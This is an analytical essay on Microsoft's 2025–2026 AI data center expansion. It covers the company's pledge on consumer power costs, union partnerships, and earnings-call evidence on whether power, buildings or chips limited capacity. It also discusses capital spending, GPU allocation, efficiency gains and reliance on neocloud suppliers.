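The pledge contains no total sum and no formula for deciding which costs a data center has caused. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won't Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the company would achieve its goals. State commissions have to approve the rates. In *Microsoft leader pushes tech industry to 'pay our way'* (O'Brien and Levy, 2026), consumer advocates complained that utilities and data center developers can keep their contracts confidential, so outsiders may never learn who is paying.

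Microsoft limited the promise to data centers it builds, owns and operates. On a strict reading, that excludes space it leases and computing it rents from companies such as Nscale. The exclusion could be large because Microsoft spends so much on leases.

A data center can raise other customers' electricity bills even if it pays its own in full. Suppose existing customers in a region pay $10 billion a year for electricity, and demand from new data centers pushes the market price up by 5%. The existing customers would pay $500 million more, even if the data centers paid for every substation and all the power they use. Something like this is already happening in PJM. O'Brien and Levy report that customers there have paid more since at least June 2025 because of data centers, and that payments to attract new power plants will probably push bills higher.

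Microsoft's best answer is to add new supply along with its new demand. It says it has contracted for 7.9 GW of new generation on the grid that covers much of the Midwest, more than double its current consumption there. That should restrain prices if the plants open before the data centers do and the grid can deliver the plants' output when demand is high, but the pledge doesn't guarantee either condition. Microsoft notes that new transmission lines can take 7 to 10 years or more, far longer than the wetlands permit Smith had complained about.

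### Unions, moratoriums and paying the neighbors

The pledge came with an agreement between Microsoft and North America's Building Trades Unions to strengthen apprenticeships in the regions where the company builds. In April 2026 the two extended their partnership, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom*. They offered millions of construction workers free courses in using AI, with credentials, and brought in a nonprofit that connects people to union apprenticeships in 34 states. The apprenticeships matter more for the shortage because AI courses don't qualify anyone to do electrical work, but Microsoft set no target for how many apprenticeships it would add.

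The partnership may do more for Microsoft's standing with its neighbors. Sean McGarvey, the unions' president, told Axios that respected local advocates help communities accept the projects. Union members have their own stake in the projects. *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026) describes electricians who have plenty of work and overtime but are at odds with communities trying to block construction.

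Smith told Axios that campaigns for local moratoriums were not hindering construction and had drawn more people into the discussion. When O'Brien and Levy asked him about a proposed pause on approvals in Wisconsin, he supported a statewide electricity plan but did not think Microsoft's project should wait for it. He may well be right that the campaigns were not hindering buildings already under way, because a moratorium mostly stops projects not yet approved, and its effect on capacity appears years later. But developers were already losing votes at the municipal boards that approve zoning and construction. By September 2026 Martucci was listing public opposition among the main obstacles to new projects, so Smith's assurance in April was at best premature.

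In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, held after Microsoft's 2026 Build conference, Ben Thompson asked Nadella why the company did not pay residents a dividend. "I'm open to all ideas here," Nadella replied, adding that the industry had to do what it takes to get permission to build. He did not commit to payments, though Microsoft could easily afford them. Giving $1,000 a year to each of 10,000 households near a 500 MW campus would cost $10 million a year, or about $44 for each GPU the campus could run.

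But payments can also raise suspicion. Amazon agreed to pay the city of Hobart, Indiana, $175 million over three years, plus $5 million for each of two building permits, and opponents said the deal gave the company undue influence over officials. Paying residents directly would avoid some of that problem but would do little for a neighbor worried about a well running dry or the loss of farmland.

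## Whether power or chips held Microsoft back through 2026

Microsoft had more demand for computing than it could serve throughout the year after Nadella's complaint, the company said on every earnings call from October 2025 to October 2026. On the first, Amy Hood blamed a lack of space or power rather than processors, but her later explanations were less definite.

In January, Microsoft (2026) told investors that demand still exceeded supply. Karl Keirstead, an analyst at UBS, asked how fast new capacity would arrive. Hood answered that Microsoft needed "power and land and facilities available" and would install processors as the buildings were finished. Every data center is built in that order, so we can't tell from her answer which part was late.

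On the April call, Microsoft (2026) said it expected to stay constrained "at least through 2026", half a year longer than Hood had forecast in October. Keirstead asked whether component shortages might stop the company from spending the roughly $120 billion it had planned for the second half of the year. Hood said she felt "quite good" about overcoming the physical limits. She said some of the work was getting capacity online, but much of it was shorter-term work to get CPUs, GPUs and storage in place. This suggests that the constraint was more equipment than buildings, though "in place" could mean installing the equipment as well as obtaining it.

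In July, Microsoft (2026) said demand exceeded supply "in a relatively extreme moment". Hood did not single out power. She credited the quarter's good results partly to faster installation and getting more work out of existing machines, and said customers bought the extra capacity almost at once.

On the October 2026 call, Hood said "we still have demand that exceeds supply" and that some outside companies had been late in delivering computing to Microsoft, according to Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Bishop (2026) noted in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* that capital spending for the quarter was $45.2 billion, below Microsoft's forecast of more than $50 billion. Some GPU contracts had slipped to the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026).

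Demand was real, since Azure's growth rose to 48% in that quarter. Still, a finance chief has some reason to talk about excess demand, because it sounds better to investors than late construction.

### What Microsoft added and what it spent

The figures below come from the four earnings calls covering Microsoft's fiscal year to June 2026. Azure's growth is year on year and excludes currency effects.

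| Quarter ending | Capacity added | Capital spending | Short-lived share | Finance leases | Azure growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | no figure | $34.9 billion | about half | $11.1 billion | 39% |
| December 2025 | nearly 1 GW | $37.5 billion | about two thirds | $6.7 billion | 38% |
| March 2026 | 1 GW | $31.9 billion | about two thirds | $4.7 billion | 39% |
| June 2026 | 1 GW | $41.0 billion | about two thirds | $5.6 billion | 43% |

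Microsoft opened 88 data centers in the year, 31 of them in the last quarter. In the nine months after Nadella said he had no warm shells (powered buildings ready for chips), the company added almost 3 GW of capacity. That would run about 1.3 million GPUs at 2.2 kW each, but the total also covers ordinary servers and storage. Microsoft was still short of capacity at the end of the nine months, so demand must have grown at least as fast as supply.

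The share of Microsoft's spending that went to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs, rose from half to two thirds within a quarter, mostly because of when leases started. Microsoft records the full value of a finance lease, which accountants treat much like a purchase, in the quarter when the lease starts, and an unusually large amount started in the September 2025 quarter. Without finance leases, the short-lived share was already about 73% in that quarter, and it was about 77% in the June 2026 quarter. The rise is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft had caught up on buildings and was now short of chips.

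Higher prices can explain the rest. In April, Hood expected higher component prices to add about $5 billion to the June quarter's spending. If all of that went to short-lived assets, excluding it brings their share of the quarter's spending back to about 73%. These estimates are rough because Hood gives the shares only as round fractions, but they give little evidence that Microsoft changed what it was buying.

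From July 2026 the shares are even harder to compare, because Microsoft now assumes that its buildings will last 25 years instead of 15. US accounting rules generally classify a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, which companies often take to mean 75% or more. A 15-year lease on a new building used to cover its whole assumed life and now covers only 60% of it. Many new building leases will therefore become operating leases, which Microsoft leaves out of capital spending. Hood cut the forecast for calendar 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion solely because of this accounting change.

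Microsoft had spent $72.9 billion in the first half of 2026, leaving about $117 billion for the rest of the year under the old forecast and $102 billion under the new one. If it planned to spend two thirds of the $117 billion on short-lived assets, the same purchases would make up about 76% of the $102 billion. A rise in their share to three quarters in late 2026 could therefore come entirely from the accounting change.

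Even a real increase in the share would not show that chips were the limit, because a company short of chips spends less on them unless higher prices make up for the missing units.

### Dock-to-live time

The closest public measure of chips waiting to be used is dock-to-live time, which runs from a chip's delivery at a data center to its first use. Nadella said in April that Microsoft had cut it by nearly 20% in its biggest regions since the start of the year. In July he said Microsoft had cut it by nearly 50% over the whole fiscal year.

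If deliveries are steady, the number of chips waiting follows from

chips waiting = chips delivered per day × days from dock to first use

Suppose Microsoft receives 1,000 GPUs a day and takes 60 days to put each one into use, so 60,000 are waiting at any time. Cutting the delay to 30 days halves that number and brings 30,000 GPUs into use early. This gain comes only once, because Microsoft still receives 1,000 a day. Those 30,000 GPUs need about 66 MW of powered space, so Microsoft could not have cut the delay this way if its halls were full. The reduction therefore suggests that warm shells became less scarce relative to incoming chips.

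But Microsoft could cut that time in other ways. Hood said the company had greatly simplified how it plugs in equipment, which would shorten the time even with the same buildings. Microsoft could also have asked its suppliers to deliver later, in which case the chips would wait in someone else's warehouse and that wait would not be counted. And if deliveries doubled while the time halved, the same number of chips would still be waiting.

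Nadella gave percentages but no number of days, and only for the largest regions. The measure also cannot show a shortage of chips, because the time a hall sits empty before GPUs arrive is not counted. Still, his figures make it unlikely that Microsoft had a large and growing stock of idle GPUs in its main regions by mid-2026, even if it had one when he complained.

### The case for chips and memory as the limit

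Prices are good evidence that chips and memory are scarce. In April, Hood attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion in spending planned for 2026 to higher component prices. If two thirds of the spending went on short-lived assets and the whole increase fell on them, Microsoft was paying about $127 billion for equipment that would otherwise have cost $102 billion, or 25% more. A buyer has little reason to pay 25% more for additional chips if it has nowhere to plug in the ones it already has.

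Memory seems to be a large part of the problem. Hood warned in January that rising memory prices would increase capital spending. By April the shortage was also hurting Microsoft's Windows business. She expected revenue from Windows licenses sold to PC makers to fall by a percentage in the high teens, and attributed about six points of the fall to memory costs, which were raising PC prices and reducing sales. PCs do not use the high-bandwidth memory that goes into AI processors, but the same few companies make both kinds, so making more for AI leaves less factory capacity for PC memory.

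Buildings, meanwhile, sometimes arrived early. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin opened in April, six weeks ahead of schedule.

A company short of power also has more ways around the problem than one short of chips. It can put gas turbines, engines or fuel cells next to a data center, either permanently or until the grid connection is ready. It could not build its own memory factory in that time to make up for a chip shortage. On-site generation usually costs more than grid power, partly because the site needs spare generators in case one fails. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running an expensive chip.

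Suppose on-site power, including the generators, costs 5 cents more per kilowatt-hour than grid power, and a GPU with its share of the server costs $40,000. Running continuously at 2.2 kW, the GPU uses about 19,300 kilowatt-hours a year, so the extra cost is about $960 a year, or $5,800 over a six-year life. Leaving the GPU idle for a year while waiting for a grid connection wastes a sixth of its life, worth about $6,700. On these assumptions, a company would do better to pay the higher price for all six years than to wait that one year. The extra cost would have to reach almost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour before waiting made sense, even without counting the revenue lost during the year.

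On this view, companies can mostly overcome power shortages by spending more, and the number of AI chips running worldwide depends on how many the factories can make.

### The case for power and buildings

The price argument shows that chips are scarce across the market, but not that Microsoft went without them. A company can pay 25% more for chips, receive all that it ordered and still lack a place to put them. Microsoft might accept the higher price because it expects the buildings to open soon or has already promised the computing to customers.

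In July, Hood also cited spot market prices as a sign of scarcity. If she meant GPU rental prices, they are little evidence of whether chips or power was the bottleneck. Customers rent GPUs that are already running, so a shortage of either chips or data centers with power would raise the price.

The order in which Microsoft commits its money is stronger evidence. In July, Hood said CPUs and GPUs had "relatively shorter lead times" and that Microsoft could hold back on buying them if demand weakened. She probably would not have said this if chips took the longest to get. She also called the timing of land and building work flexible, but delaying a building is much easier than speeding one up.

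The late deliveries in autumn 2026 also suggest that data centers, rather than chips, held Microsoft back. Microsoft did not name the suppliers. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*, relaying The Information, reports that people familiar with the matter said one was IREN, whose project at Childress, Texas, was running late. Microsoft had agreed to spend $9.7 billion over five years on servers there, with deliveries beginning in 2026. IREN was under pressure from rising borrowing costs. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reports that Business Insider used satellite images to investigate the cause, and the ServerNews headline describes the delays as problems with construction. At Loughton the obstacle was the grid connection.

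Nvidia supports IREN and several similar companies, so they should be better placed than most to get GPUs. They were late anyway, which suggests that something other than a lack of GPUs delayed them. Electricity was not always the cause, though, as expensive loans and slow builders can also leave a company without a warm shell. It is also unclear how much of Microsoft's $5 billion shortfall in spending came from IREN.

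The calculation also overstates how much on-site generation helps, because it assumes that the generators arrive promptly. A developer may have to wait for turbines, a gas connection and an air permit, and if those take as long as a grid connection, the GPU sits idle anyway. Microsoft's retreat from Nscale's West Virginia and Loughton sites suggests that it may also be reluctant to rely on power generated on site.

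Nadella's description was probably right for Microsoft in autumn 2025, when Hood independently gave much the same account. By mid-2026 both supply chains were tight. Chips and memory had become much more expensive, but the clearest delays, in October, were in finished data centers. The case for chips as the bottleneck is stronger for the world as a whole, because a GPU that Microsoft cannot house can go to a rival with room for it.

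### Who gets the computing first

Microsoft serves its own products before most of its cloud customers. Hood said in January that new GPUs go first to meet growing use of Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, its assistants for office work and programming. Research and product development come next, and Azure gets the rest. The company also has to replace old servers. Hood suggested that investors treat her Azure forecast as a guide to the capacity she had allocated to it, rather than a measure of demand.

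This policy slowed Azure's growth. Hood said that growth in the December quarter would have been over 40%, instead of 38% or 39% depending on currency, if all the GPUs that came online in the second half of 2025 had gone to Azure. Microsoft put Azure's revenue for the previous fiscal year at more than $75 billion, so each percentage point of growth sustained for a year is worth at least $750 million. Microsoft gave up that revenue in the hope of earning more from its own software and keeping its researchers supplied. The policy also means Azure's growth can speed up or slow down without any change in the supply of power or chips.

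Microsoft cannot reallocate much of its fleet. Hood said that customers had already contracted for most of the useful life of many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying, and that some of its largest customers had contracted for the entire life. These contracts protect Microsoft if demand falls, but leave it less capacity to offer new customers during a shortage.

### More work per watt

Microsoft can also get more output from the power it already has. Nadella said in January that the key measure was "tokens per watt per dollar", where tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process. When power is the limit, doing 40% more work per watt adds as much output as 40% more powered capacity, and it doesn't require another substation.

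Microsoft reported in July that its own MAI models got 40% more performance per watt on Maia 200, an AI processor it designed and first brought online in January. With that gain, a 100 MW hall full of Maia 200s would do the work of a 140 MW hall without it. But Nadella did not say what he was comparing the chip with, and the figure covers only Microsoft's own models. For the wider fleet he emphasized cost, saying Maia 200 delivered 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware Microsoft had from other companies.

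Maia reduces Microsoft's dependence on Nvidia but does not fully avoid the chip shortage, because it still needs advanced silicon and high-bandwidth memory. Better software gets more work from each chip and each watt. Nadella said, for example, that Microsoft had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads between January and July. Such gains help whether chips or power are scarce, so Microsoft's interest in them does not show which one it lacks.

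### Renting from smaller clouds

Microsoft rents computing from Nscale, Lambda, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN because it cannot build fast enough itself, according to 信報財經新聞. These companies, often called neoclouds, specialize in AI computing. A finished neocloud site comes with the building, power and chips, so renting one gets around a shortage of power or chips, but if the site is late, Microsoft has to wait for all three.

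In October, Hood mentioned late deliveries from outside suppliers on an earnings call for the third time. 信報財經新聞 relays a Bloomberg report that some senior Microsoft executives had come to regret the deals. Microsoft was tightening its involvement with Nebius, IREN and Nscale projects, leaving those it considered risky, and debating internally whether to sign any more. IREN has pushed its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

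Microsoft has little room to be selective about its suppliers. Herrera reports that the AI company Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, or almost $7 billion a year. Microsoft turned to the neoclouds because it could not open its own data centers quickly enough, and if it drops its slower suppliers, it will have to serve more of that demand from its own data centers.
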